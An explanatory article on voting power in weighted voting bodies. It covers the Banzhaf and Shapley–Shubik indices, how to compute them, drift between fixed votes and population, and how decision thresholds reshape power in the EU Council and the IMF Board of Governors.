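# Measuring the gap between fixed voting weights and actual power or population

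## Voting weights, voting power and the size of the group represented

In weighted voting, members cast different numbers of votes. Shareholders in a company vote in proportion to their shares, and member countries of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) vote largely in proportion to their subscribed capital. A treaty, statute or charter usually fixes the numbers of votes, which may then stay the same for decades while the populations and economies they represent change.

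A famous example in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) shows that the number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to its power. Three members, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs at least 51 to pass. A cannot pass a proposal alone, but it can with the support of either B (99 votes together) or C (51). B and C together have only 50 votes, so they cannot pass one without A. B and C therefore have equal power, and B's 48 extra votes never affect an outcome.

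One published version of this example contains an error. *The average representation* (Kaniovski and Kurz, 2014) uses the same votes and requires a total that exceeds 50, but assigns each member a third of the power on the ground that any two can pass a motion. B and C cannot, because their combined votes only equal 50. Moving one vote from A to C would give 49, 49 and 2 votes, a case that appears in *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022). Any two members would then have at least 51 votes, so A would lose its advantage and each member would have a third of the power.

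### Weighted games, winning coalitions and swings

Voting theorists call such a body a weighted voting game, a term from game theory. It consists of a set of members, a voting weight for each member (the number or share of votes the rule gives it), and a decision threshold (the number or share of votes needed to pass a proposal). Each member must cast all its votes the same way, for or against. The usual notation is [q; w₁, w₂, …, wₙ], where q is the threshold and wᵢ is the weight of member i, so the body above is written [51; 50, 49, 1].

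Most of this literature calls the threshold the "quota". Petróczy (2025) points out in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that this can cause confusion at the IMF, where a country's quota is its financial subscription. The IMF also uses "voting power" to mean a country's share of the votes, which is a weight, not a measure of power.

A coalition is any set of members who might vote for a proposal together, whether or not they agreed to do so beforehand. It is a winning coalition if its combined weight reaches the threshold, and a losing one otherwise. A member has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. In [51; 50, 49, 1], the winning coalitions are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. A has three swings, one in each coalition. B has one, in {A, B}, and C has one, in {A, C}. Neither B nor C has a swing in {A, B, C}, because A and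 the other member would still win. Theorists call a member with no swings a dummy.

A priori voting power is a member's chance of being decisive, based on the voting rule alone. It leaves out what members want, how strongly they want it and how well they negotiate. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, compare it to equality before the law, which is formal and does not promise equal results. Their example is the Council of Ministers of the European Union, whose 1995 rule gave ten votes to each of the four largest member states. This equalised only the part of their influence that came from the rule itself, and nobody supposed that the four would have equal influence over decisions.

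The simplest way to turn swings into a measure of power is to take each member's share of all the swings. This share is called the Banzhaf index, and in the three-member body it is 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

### The gap at the start and the gap that grows

Weight and power both come from the voting rule, but the yardstick share depends on a standard chosen from outside it, such as population or economic size. It is the share of votes a member would have if votes followed that standard. In an invented example, regions A, B and C had 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the population when they adopted their rule, and their shares of the votes matched exactly. Thirty years later, C's share of the population has grown and nobody has amended the rule, so C's yardstick share has risen while its weight and power have stayed the same.

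| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting weight (% of votes) | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| A priori voting power (% of swings) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Population share at adoption (%) | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Population share thirty years later (%) | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The gap between weight and power exists from the day the weights are adopted. A has ten percentage points more power than weight, B has 29 points less, and C has 19 points more. This gap does not depend on population, so thirty years of migration and births do not change it. The gap between weight and the yardstick, here population, is zero at adoption. Thirty years later, A's share of the votes is ten points above its share of the population, B's is nine points above, and C's is 19 points below. Drift is the change, between two dates, in the gap between a fixed share and its yardstick share.

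The same member can have too many votes for its population and too little power. By the later date, B has 49 per cent of the votes and 40 per cent of the people, but its share of power is only half its share of population. C has far too few votes for its population, but its share of power happens to equal its share of population. Resetting the votes to match population does not make power match population. If the votes become 40, 40 and 20 and the threshold stays at 51, any two regions can pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power. C then has as much power as each of the other regions, with half the population.

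Luxembourg had no a priori voting power in the Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972, even though it had many votes for its population. It held one vote, the other five members held four or two each, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. West Germany had about 160 times as many people as Luxembourg but only four times as many votes, according to Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*. Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because their weights were all even numbers.

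The gap between weight and power can also change, but only when someone alters the weights, the threshold or the membership. Luxembourg gained power when new members joined in 1973, 1981 and 1995, which Felsenthal and Machover attribute mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. Under the 1981 rule, Luxembourg had two votes and Denmark and Ireland had three each, but all three had the same a priori power because Luxembourg could have exchanged weights with either of the others without changing the result of any possible vote.

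The gap between weight and power is hard to measure because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same winning coalitions. Kaniovski and Kurz (2015), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, take the game [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], in which any two of the first three members win and the fourth is a dummy. The weights 34, 33, 33 and 0 give the same game. Each of the first three members has a third of the power in both versions, but the absolute differences between weight and power add up to about 57 percentage points in the first and little more than one in the second. They argue that it is therefore unclear which set of weights the power distribution should be compared to.

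This objection seems strongest for abstract games. In a real institution, the written weights often have a meaning of their own (an IMF quota also determines what a country contributes and can borrow), and members care whether their power matches their weight. Even so, a large gap between weight and power may only reflect the particular numbers the drafters chose, so it does not by itself prove that a rule is unfair.

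### What a measure of drift depends on

Measuring drift requires choosing a benchmark, a way to add up the members' differences, and the dates to compare, and each choice can affect the result.

The choice of yardstick matters most because it determines what counts as a gap. Each American state has two senators, although California has roughly 70 times the population of Wyoming. The gap is enormous and changes with every census if votes are meant to follow population, but there is no gap, however many people migrate, if states are meant to be equal. The older rules of the EU Council fell between these two principles. Felsenthal and Machover describe them as giving larger countries more votes, but deliberately not in strict proportion to population. A strictly proportional yardstick would therefore treat as a defect something that the founders intended. The choice of yardstick is not arbitrary,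 but any measure of drift depends on a judgement about what votes ought to follow, and that judgement must be defended separately.

Petróczy uses a small example to compare three ways of measuring the gap between two sets of shares. One set is 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and the other is 50, 30 and 20. Adding the absolute differences gives 20 percentage points. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is about 14. The third measure, the maximal ratio, is the largest factor by which any member's two shares differ. Here it is 2, because the last member has 10 per cent in one set and 20 in the other. Both distances treat a move from 40 to 30 and a move from 10 to 20 as equally large, but the ratio is higher for the second move because the share doubles. This matters in a body with many very small members, where a country could lose half of a tiny share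 and barely change either distance.

In *Approximating Power by Weights*, Kurz (2018) compares weight with power by adding up the absolute differences between them. In his example, a company has three large shareholders with 35, 34 and 17 per cent of the votes, and the remaining 14 per cent is widely spread. Under simple majority, any two of the large shareholders can pass a proposal and the small ones never make a difference, so each large shareholder has a third of the power and the rest have none. The differences add up to 32.67 percentage points. The same method can compare weight with a benchmark such as population, and half the sum is the share of votes that would have to move between members to close the gap. In the invented union of regions, the differences at the later date are 10, 9 and 19 points, and half their sum is 19, which is C's shortfall. The maximal ratio for the same data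 is 20, because C has 20 per cent of the people and 1 per cent of the votes, so two correct measures can give very different impressions of the same gap.

A total can also hide changes in the gaps of individual members. Suppose one region's share of the votes is five points too high and another's is five points too low, and the two swap positions between censuses. The total gap is ten points at both censuses, so the drift in the total is zero even though each region's position has reversed. The total should therefore appear alongside the figures for each member.

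The start date of a measurement determines how much of the present gap counts as drift and how much as part of the original bargain. In 1976 India amended its constitution to tie each state's seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to the 1971 census. The freeze was to last until 2000, and parliament later extended it to 2026. Legislators wanted to avoid taking seats from states whose family planning programmes succeeded, so they knew that seats and population would diverge. Measuring from 1971 counts all of the divergence since then as drift, whereas measuring from 2000 treats nearly three decades of it as part of the baseline.

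### Where the measurements have mattered

The gap was first studied in legislatures. Felsenthal and Machover trace a crude early attempt to measure voting power to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787. The issue reached the American courts in the 1960s. Waither, in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, recounts that the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) opened the way to reapportionment by population, and that the New York courts ruled in 1967 that weighted voting could be part of such schemes. The same courts accepted the Banzhaf value, a count of swings named after the jurist John F. Banzhaf, as a measure of voting power. They were therefore dealing with both the gap between representation and population, which weighted voting could narrow, and the gap between voting weights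 and power, which the Banzhaf value could measure.

Many such studies have examined the Council of the European Union, partly because each enlargement forced governments to bargain over weights again. The Council's present rule is harder to summarise because it counts both member states and their populations. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) models this rule as a combination of three weighted voting games, so a state no longer has a single weight to compare with its power.

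The IMF uses a formula to calculate a quota share for each of its 191 members from economic data. Petróczy, citing Tran (2024), reports that actual shares still differ substantially from the calculated ones, even after a general review of quotas that took a major step towards recognising emerging economies.

The same questions arise when the designers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system give fixed weights to stakeholders, meaning the people, groups or institutions whose interests the system's objective should count. If a design document gives one group a weight of 20 per cent, the system's outputs may not respond to that group's preferences to a matching degree, and the weight may no longer fit the group's size or stake some years later. Little has been published on either problem. The voting measures cannot be applied directly, because an AI objective need not involve a vote or a threshold,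 and without a threshold there are no swings to count.

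## How the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are calculated

The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a member has a swing. The Shapley–Shubik index counts the orders of arrival in which a member is pivotal. Members join a coalition one at a time, and the pivotal member is the one whose arrival turns it from losing to winning. In the body with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A is pivotal in four of the six possible orders, and B and C are pivotal in one each. A's share of the power is 67 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index, compared with 60 per cent on the Banzhaf index.

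### Origins of the two indices

Lionel Penrose published the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, since a voter with no influence would still be on the winning side half the time by luck. He observed that this amount is half the voter's chance of being decisive, and in a short 1952 book he doubled it, defining power as the chance of being decisive. To make a world assembly fair, he proposed that a nation's power be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. As Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*, later researchers forgot his work and reinvented much of it.

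In 1953 Lloyd Shapley defined a value for cooperative games, which game theorists usually read as the share of a fixed prize that each player can expect. Shapley and Martin Shubik applied this value to voting bodies, including the United States Congress, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They began by noting that the design of a legislature may go on for many years, with frequent revisions to reflect changes.

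Banzhaf rejected the Shapley–Shubik index in his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* because he thought its game-theoretic assumptions did not fit legislatures. He proposed counting the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome, and comparing two legislators by the ratio of their counts. At first he denied making any assumption about how likely each combination was, but by 1968 he wrote that all combinations were equally likely in advance. His *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, published the same year, applied the analysis to the Electoral College.

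Banzhaf's best-known case was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. In the usual account, two supervisors from Hempstead had nine votes each, North Hempstead had seven, Oyster Bay three, and Glen Cove and Long Beach one each, and a proposal needed 16 of the 30 votes to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, but one of them with all three small members had at most 14 votes. Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach therefore had no swings.

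Accounts of the figures in this example differ. By some accounts, a cap on Hempstead's votes had reduced the total from 36 to 30, but the board still required 19 to pass a measure. With that threshold, no member is powerless. The swings become 15, 15, 9, 9, 1 and 1, and Oyster Bay has as much power with three votes as North Hempstead has with seven. Milefoot, a mathematics website, lists another allocation for 1964, with 31 votes for each Hempstead supervisor, 28 for Oyster Bay, 21 for North Hempstead, two for each of the others and a threshold of 58. The original finding holds under this allocation. North Hempstead, the two smallest members and any one of the three largest have at most 56 votes together, so North Hempstead had no power despite holding 18 per cent of the votes.

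In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York judges cited Banzhaf's article when they warned that a small town with its own weighted vote might affect legislation less than it would as part of a larger district. Nassau County kept weighted voting and revised the weights. *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (2d Cir. 1984) concerned a local law that changed them after the 1980 census. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (E.D.N.Y. 1993), the plaintiffs described the board's system as a method that Banzhaf himself had devised.

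James Coleman reinvented the measure again in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work. He objected to treating a vote as a contest for a prize, because the consequences of a bill come with it and the winners cannot divide them up as they like. He asked instead who controls whether the voting body acts. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose–Banzhaf approach differs from Shapley and Shubik's in this respect, since it treats power as influence over outcomes rather than as an expected share of a prize.

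### The formulas

Let n be the number of members and ηᵢ the number of coalitions in which member i has a swing. The other n − 1 members can split into supporters and opponents in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. The absolute Banzhaf index is the fraction of those splits in which i's vote settles the outcome:

ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The share of swings used so far is the normalised Banzhaf index, and its figures for the whole body add up to 1:

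βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The Shapley–Shubik index has one term for each coalition of other members that loses without i and wins with i. If such a coalition has s members, its term is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, and the index is the sum:

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

Here s! (s factorial) is the number of orders in which s members can arrive. The coalition can arrive before i in s! orders and the remaining members after i in (n − s − 1)! orders, so i joins this coalition in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! possible orders. Unlike the Banzhaf index, this formula weights each swing according to the size of the coalition i joins. In a body of five, a swing is worth 1/5 if i joins nobody or all four others, 1/20 if i joins one or three of them, and 1/30 if i joins two.

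The absolute and normalised Banzhaf indices can move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of a body where three members have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a proposal needs three votes. The first member is decisive when the other two voters both say yes, which happens in a quarter of cases (its absolute index), and it has a third of all the swings (its normalised index). If the fourth member receives a vote and the threshold stays at three, the first member gains influence because proposals pass more easily. It is now decisive in three eighths of cases, but its share of the swings falls to a quarter. Many researchers, including Felsenthal and Machover, had wrongly taken a fall in the normalised index to mean that a member had become less powerful.

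The normalised Banzhaf index is easy to compare with vote shares and population shares, since all three add up to 100 per cent, but it cannot show by itself whether a change of rule between two dates raised or lowered a member's influence. The Shapley–Shubik index has the same limitation, because its total is always 1. In a three-person committee, for example, each member's Shapley–Shubik index is one third under both majority rule and unanimity, while the absolute Banzhaf index is one half under majority rule and one quarter under unanimity.

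### The Council of 1958

The Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, was small enough that both indices can be calculated by hand. In 1958 West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Seven coalitions could reach 12 votes without Luxembourg. Four consisted of the three large states with Belgium, the Netherlands, both or neither. The other three consisted of two large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg could join any of these seven or stay out, so 14 of the 64 possible coalitions were winning. Luxembourg had no swing in any of them, because the other states' weights were all even and could never add up to 11.

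West Germany had a swing in five of the seven coalitions. Three of these contained all the large states and at most one of Belgium and the Netherlands, and two contained one other large state and both Belgium and the Netherlands. When all five states voted yes, West Germany's vote was not needed, because the other four had 12 votes without it. Each coalition could form with or without Luxembourg, so the five swings double to ten. Belgium had a swing only in the three coalitions that combined it with the Netherlands and two large states, which doubles to six. With ten swings for each large state and six each for Belgium and the Netherlands, the Council had 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 42 swings in total.

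Luxembourg's place in the order never matters for the Shapley–Shubik index, so we need to count only the 120 orders of the other five states. West Germany was pivotal if it arrived third, after France and Italy, which happens in 2! × 2! = 4 orders. It was also pivotal whenever it arrived fourth, which happens in 4! = 24 orders. Its index is therefore 28/120, or 7/30. Belgium was pivotal only when it arrived fourth, after the Netherlands and two large states, which happens in 18 orders, so its index is 18/120, or 3/20.

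| | West Germany, France, Italy (each) | Belgium, Netherlands (each) | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of votes (%) | 23.5 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Swings | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Absolute Banzhaf (%) | 31.3 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Normalised Banzhaf (%) | 23.8 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik (%) | 23.3 | 15.0 | 0 |

The two indices give similar results here. The large states' share of power was close to their share of the votes, and Belgium and the Netherlands gained most of the power that Luxembourg lost.

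Penrose's original definition relates the absolute figures to how often a state is on the winning side. If every state votes yes or no at random, this happens about 66 per cent of the time for West Germany, about 59 per cent for Belgium, and exactly half the time for Luxembourg. Coleman called the share of possible combinations that pass the power of a collectivity to act. In the Council, 14 of the 64 combinations pass, or 22 per cent. West Germany has a swing in ten of the 14 winning coalitions, so its power to prevent action, by Coleman's measure, is 71 per cent. It could turn ten of the 50 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them, so its power to initiate action is only 20 per cent. Neither the normalised Banzhaf index nor the Shapley–Shubik index shows this difference between blocking and initiating.

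Luxembourg had no power because no other member had an odd number of votes. Numbers and Shapes points out that a new state with one vote would have given Luxembourg some influence. In this Council of seven, with the threshold still at 12, Luxembourg's vote would be decisive when the other states voting in favour had exactly 11 votes. This would happen in six of the 64 combinations of the other six states, each made up of two large states, either Belgium or the Netherlands, and the newcomer. Luxembourg's absolute index would have risen from zero to about 9 per cent, even though it still had one vote.

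### Two models of how members vote

If every member votes yes or no by an independent toss of a fair coin, all combinations of votes are equally likely, and a member's absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that their vote decides the outcome. The calculation is straightforward, but there are objections about how well this model fits real voters, which a later section discusses.

A different model leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. Philip Straffin, whose results Napel (2017) summarises in *Voting Power*, assumed that every member votes yes with the same probability p, which represents the proposal's general appeal and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a given p, the chance that a particular group of s other members votes yes and the remaining n − s − 1 vote no is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaging this over all values of p gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the term in the Shapley–Shubik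 formula. If each member instead has its own p, drawn separately, the result is the absolute Banzhaf index again.

Because members share a common leaning in Straffin's model, any two of them vote the same way two thirds of the time, compared with half the time in the coin model. Large majorities are also common, since every number of yes votes from none to all is equally likely. In the Council of 1958, a proposal would pass 35 per cent of the time under Straffin's model and 22 per cent of the time under the coin model.

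Felsenthal and Machover object that a common p makes the voters behave like clones, so the Shapley–Shubik index, read as a measure of influence, is no longer truly a priori. This seems right about Straffin's derivation, but the index has other foundations. In one that Napel describes, members have preferred policies on a scale, such as from low to high spending, and each member's position is drawn independently from the same distribution. The pivotal member is the one at the median position, weighted by votes, whose preferred policy no other proposal can beat. A member's index is the probability of being pivotal.

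As a rough guide based on these models, Napel recommends the Banzhaf index for yes-or-no votes on proposals from an outsider who does not adjust them to the members' wishes, and the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies that shape their own proposals along a scale. For committees that mainly divide money, he recommends neither and suggests the nucleolus, a game-theory solution with a better basis in bargaining models.

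### The axioms

Theorists have also tried to settle the choice by listing properties (axioms) that a good index should have and proving that only one index has them all. The absolute Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices share three such properties. The first is that a member's power doesn't depend on its name, and the second is that a dummy has zero power. The third, the transfer property, applies to any two voting rules for the same members. A member's power under the first rule plus its power under the second must equal its power when a proposal has to pass both rules plus its power when a proposal has to pass at least one.

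Suppose one rule requires the consent of A and B, and another requires the consent of A and C. Satisfying both rules requires all three members. Satisfying at least one requires A and either B or C, the same requirement as in the familiar body with 50, 49 and 1 votes.

| A's power | A and B | A and C | Both rules | At least one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
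| Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

In each of the first two rows, the first two entries add up to 1, and so do the last two. In the third row, the last two entries add up to 14/15, so the normalised Banzhaf index fails the test.

The two main indices differ only in a fourth axiom, which fixes the total of the members' power. If the total must be 1, only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all four axioms, as Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975. If it must equal the number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, only the absolute Banzhaf index does, as Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979. Shapley and Shubik claimed in 1954 that every other way of assigning power led to logical inconsistency. According to Felsenthal and Machover, this claim was false because the proof behind it covered cooperative games in general and did not carry over to yes-or-no voting.

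The axioms therefore do not show which index is correct. Whether power should have a constant total is part of the earlier disagreement over whether power means a share of a fixed prize or influence over decisions, the total of which need not be fixed.

### One large member among many small ones

The two indices always rank the members of a weighted voting game in the same order, and a member with more votes never ranks below one with fewer. Their values are also often close. For a body whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with a threshold of 51, Napel calculates that the largest member has 44 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index and 45 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index.

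The two indices diverge when one large member faces many small ones. Suppose one member has 20 per cent of the votes, 100 others have 0.8 per cent each, and a proposal needs 50 per cent. The large member is decisive if from 38 to 62 of the small members vote yes. With fewer, the proposal fails however the large member votes, and with more, it passes anyway.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the large member is equally likely to arrive in any of 101 positions, with 0 to 100 small members ahead of it. It is pivotal in 25 of those positions, so its index is 25/101, or 24.75 per cent. Arnell, Chen and colleagues (2020) derive general formulas for bodies with this structure in *On Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik Fixed Points and Divisor Voting Systems*, and their formula for this index gives the same result.

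The Banzhaf index, which treats each vote as a coin toss, gives a very different figure. The number of heads in 100 tosses falls between 38 and 62 nearly 99 per cent of the time, so the large member is almost always decisive. Each small member is decisive in only about 0.34 per cent of cases, which adds up to 34 per cent for all hundred. Dividing the large member's 99 by the total of 133 gives a normalised Banzhaf index of about 74 per cent.

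The gap widens as the small members become more numerous. Petróczy divides the same 80 per cent of the votes among different numbers of them:

| Number of small members | Large member, normalised Banzhaf (%) | Large member, Shapley–Shubik (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67 | 25.49 |
| 100 | 74.40 | 24.75 |
| 200 | 97.74 | 24.88 |
| 300 | 99.89 | 24.92 |

Suppose one large member holds 20 per cent of the votes and a very large number of small members, who vote by coin toss, hold the rest. Close to half of the small members' votes will be in favour, which is about 40 per cent of the total. The large member's support raises this to about 60 per cent, so the proposal passes exactly when the large member supports it, and the Banzhaf index approaches 100 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik index approaches w/(1 − w), where w is the large member's share of the votes, or one quarter in this case. It is lower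 because, with a common p, the small members seldom split evenly, and most proposals pass or fail by a wide margin whatever the large member does.

A member with a fifth of the votes thus has either a quarter of the power or nearly all of it, depending on whether the small members' opinions are independent, which cannot be calculated from the voting rule. Petróczy uses only the Banzhaf index for the IMF, which has a few large members and many very small ones. She cites Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence in such bodies.

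When every member has a small share of the votes, the choice of index matters much less. Under certain conditions, the ratio of two members' power approaches the ratio of their votes as a body grows. Mathematicians have proved this for the Shapley–Shubik index at any threshold short of unanimity, and for the Banzhaf index at a simple majority. The body need not be very large for the two ratios to be close. In 1787, Luther Martin feared that the large states would have disproportionate power in the House of Representatives if each of the 13 delegations voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover found that in this case the delegations' Banzhaf power was almost exactly proportional to their seats.

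### Calculating the indices for large bodies

The most direct method is to go through every coalition and test whether each member has a swing. A computer can represent coalitions as binary numbers. In a body of five, the number 21 is 10101 in binary and stands for the coalition of the first, third and fifth members, so counting from 0 to 31 covers every coalition once. The method works for any voting rule, including rules that no single set of weights can express.

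Every additional member doubles the number of coalitions. The six members of the 1958 Council could form 64. The Electoral College, with 50 states and the District of Columbia as members, has 2⁵¹, or about 2.25 quadrillion. A computer that tested a billion coalitions a second would need about 26 days to check them all. The IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10⁵⁷ coalitions, which would take the same computer about 10⁴¹ years.

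Many coalitions have the same total weight, however, and a program can count them together. The generating function method does this by multiplying one factor, 1 + xʷ, for each member with w votes. After multiplication, the coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that many votes. To find West Germany's swings in the Council of 1958, multiply the factors of the other five states:

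(1 + x⁴)²(1 + x²)²(1 + x)

West Germany has a swing when the others have between 8 and 11 votes. The coefficients of x⁸, x⁹, x¹⁰ and x¹¹ are 3, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 10, as before. For Luxembourg the product is (1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)². It contains only even powers of x, so the coefficient of x¹¹ is zero.

In practice, a program uses dynamic programming to build a table with one entry for each possible total, updating the table as it adds members one by one. For the Electoral College, the table needs 539 entries, for totals from 0 to 538. The Shapley–Shubik index needs a larger table because the program must also record how many members each coalition has. Irwin Mann and Shapley used generating functions for the Electoral College in 1962, after earlier using random samples.

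Decision diagrams are another exact method. The program goes through the members in turn, branching on yes or no, and merges branches that leave the remaining members in the same situation. Petróczy used such software to calculate exact Banzhaf indices for all 191 IMF members at every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. In her comparison, the number of steps is proportional to n2ⁿ for direct enumeration but only to nq log q for decision diagrams, where q is the threshold in votes.

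For rules with several chambers or several kinds of weight, it can help to treat the rule as a logical function whose inputs are the members' votes. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) does this for parliaments with two and three chambers, and saves work by grouping members with identical roles. It also includes a formula that is useful for calculating swings by hand. A member's swings equal twice the number of winning coalitions that include it, minus the number of all winning coalitions. For example, West Germany belonged to 12 of the Council's 14 winning coalitions, so it had 2 × 12 − 14 = 10 swings.

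Sampling can estimate the indices when an exact calculation would take too long. The program draws random coalitions for the Banzhaf index, or random orders of arrival for the Shapley–Shubik index, and records how often each member is decisive. The estimates are correct on average but have large relative errors for members with little power. With 10,000 random coalitions, the typical error for a state like West Germany in 1958 is about half a percentage point on an absolute index of 31 per cent. For one of the small members in the 100-member example, the typical error is about a sixth of the index. Comparing power with weight by the maximal ratio, which depends on the worst-placed member, would require a much larger sample or an exact method.

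No fast exact method is likely to exist for all weights. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) shows that computing either index is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle when each proposed solution is easy to check. It credits the Banzhaf result to earlier work by Prasad and Kelly. A fast method for either index would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, which few computer scientists expect. The dynamic programming method is consistent with this because the size of its table depends on the values of the weights. Adding one digit to every weight makes the input only slightly longer but the table about ten times as large.

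Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra mainly studied how hard it is to tell which of two voting rules gives a member more power, a question that arises whenever a body revises its weights. They prove that, for both indices, this comparison is complete for a class called PP (probabilistic polynomial time). PP contains all of NP, the class to which many famously hard puzzles belong, so in the worst case it is hard to determine even whether a member's power has risen or fallen.

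## How the decision threshold separates voting power from voting weight

A voting body can change its members' power without changing how many votes they have, by raising or lowering the share of votes a proposal needs. In the body where A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, B and C each have 20 per cent of the swings when the threshold is 51. If the threshold rises to 52, A and C can no longer pass a proposal together, so C loses all its power and A and B have half each. If the threshold rises to 100, every member has a veto and a third of the power, even though C has only one vote.

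### The IMF's Board of Governors

The Board of Governors decides the IMF's major issues. Its 191 members have a fixed number of basic votes each, plus further votes in proportion to their quotas. Most decisions need half the votes, but some important ones need 85 per cent. In the April 2026 revision of her study, Petróczy kept the votes as they stand and varied only the threshold, from 50 to 87 per cent. Her normalised Banzhaf indices for eight members show how much depends on it:

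| | Share of votes (%) | Power at 50% threshold (%) | Power at 85% threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 | 23.26 | 2.90 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 5.54 | 2.90 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Italy | 3.02 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| India | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.73 |
| Norway | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Iceland | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has nearly seven percentage points more power than weight. The other 190 members have 83.51 per cent of the votes but 76.74 per cent of the power, and they share the loss fairly evenly. Japan has about 90 per cent as much power as weight, and Brazil about 92 per cent. This pattern is familiar in voting bodies with one large member and many small ones.

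At an 85 per cent threshold, the pattern reverses. The seven largest members have less voting power than voting weight, and the other 184 have more. The United States has 2.7 times as many votes as Japan, but their shares of power are equal to two decimal places.

Between these two thresholds, the American share falls steadily. The shares of other large countries rise and then fall, those of Norway and Luxembourg peak at a higher threshold, and Iceland's peaks only close to unanimity. At unanimity, weight no longer matters. As Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) note in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, every member's normalised index then approaches 1/n. In the IMF that would be 0.52 per cent each, about 18 times Tuvalu's share of the votes.

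A high threshold has a milder effect in a body without a dominant member. Under the Treaty of Nice, a proposal in the Council of the European Union needed 255 of 345 votes, or 73.9 per cent. Ruff (2009) calculates in *Optimal Quota in a Mixed Fairness Model* that Germany had 8.41 per cent of the votes but 7.78 per cent of the power, and Malta 0.87 per cent of the votes but 0.94 per cent of the power.

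### Measuring the distance between power and weight

To find the threshold at which power comes closest to weight, Petróczy needed a single figure for the gap across all 191 members. She used the three measures from her small example of two sets of shares: the sum of the absolute differences (the Manhattan distance), the Euclidean distance and the maximal ratio. She added a fourth, Pearson's correlation, which is the covariance of power and weight divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the members' power, plotted against their weight, lies exactly on a rising straight line. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar had used this correlation in 2019 for the IMF's Executive Board.

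These measures can rank the same gaps differently. Suppose four members have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the votes, and compare three invented sets of power shares:

| Power shares (%) | Manhattan (points) | Euclidean (points) | Maximal ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 24, 20, 10 | 12 | 8.5 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 36, 33, 17, 14 | 14 | 7.1 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 49, 33, 17, 1 | 24 | 13.4 | 10 | 1.00 |

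The first set is closest to the votes by the Manhattan distance and the maximal ratio. The second is closest by the Euclidean distance, which penalises a few large differences more than several moderate ones. The third is furthest from the votes by all three measures, and its smallest member has a tenth of the power it would have if power were proportional to votes. But its correlation is perfect, because each member's power is a fixed multiple of its weight minus a constant. A high correlation therefore does not show that power matches weight, and correlation seems the least suitable of the four measures.

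For the IMF, all four measures find that power best matches voting weight at almost the same threshold. The Manhattan distance is smallest at 59 per cent, and the other three measures indicate the best match at 58 per cent. At 58 per cent, the United States has 16.93 per cent of the power and 16.49 per cent of the votes. The maximal ratio is 1.0272, for Japan, so every member's power differs from its weight by less than 3 per cent of that weight. At a 50 per cent threshold, the American ratio is 1.41 and the Manhattan distance is about 13.5 points. At 85 per cent, the ratio is 5.7 and the distance is about 50 points.

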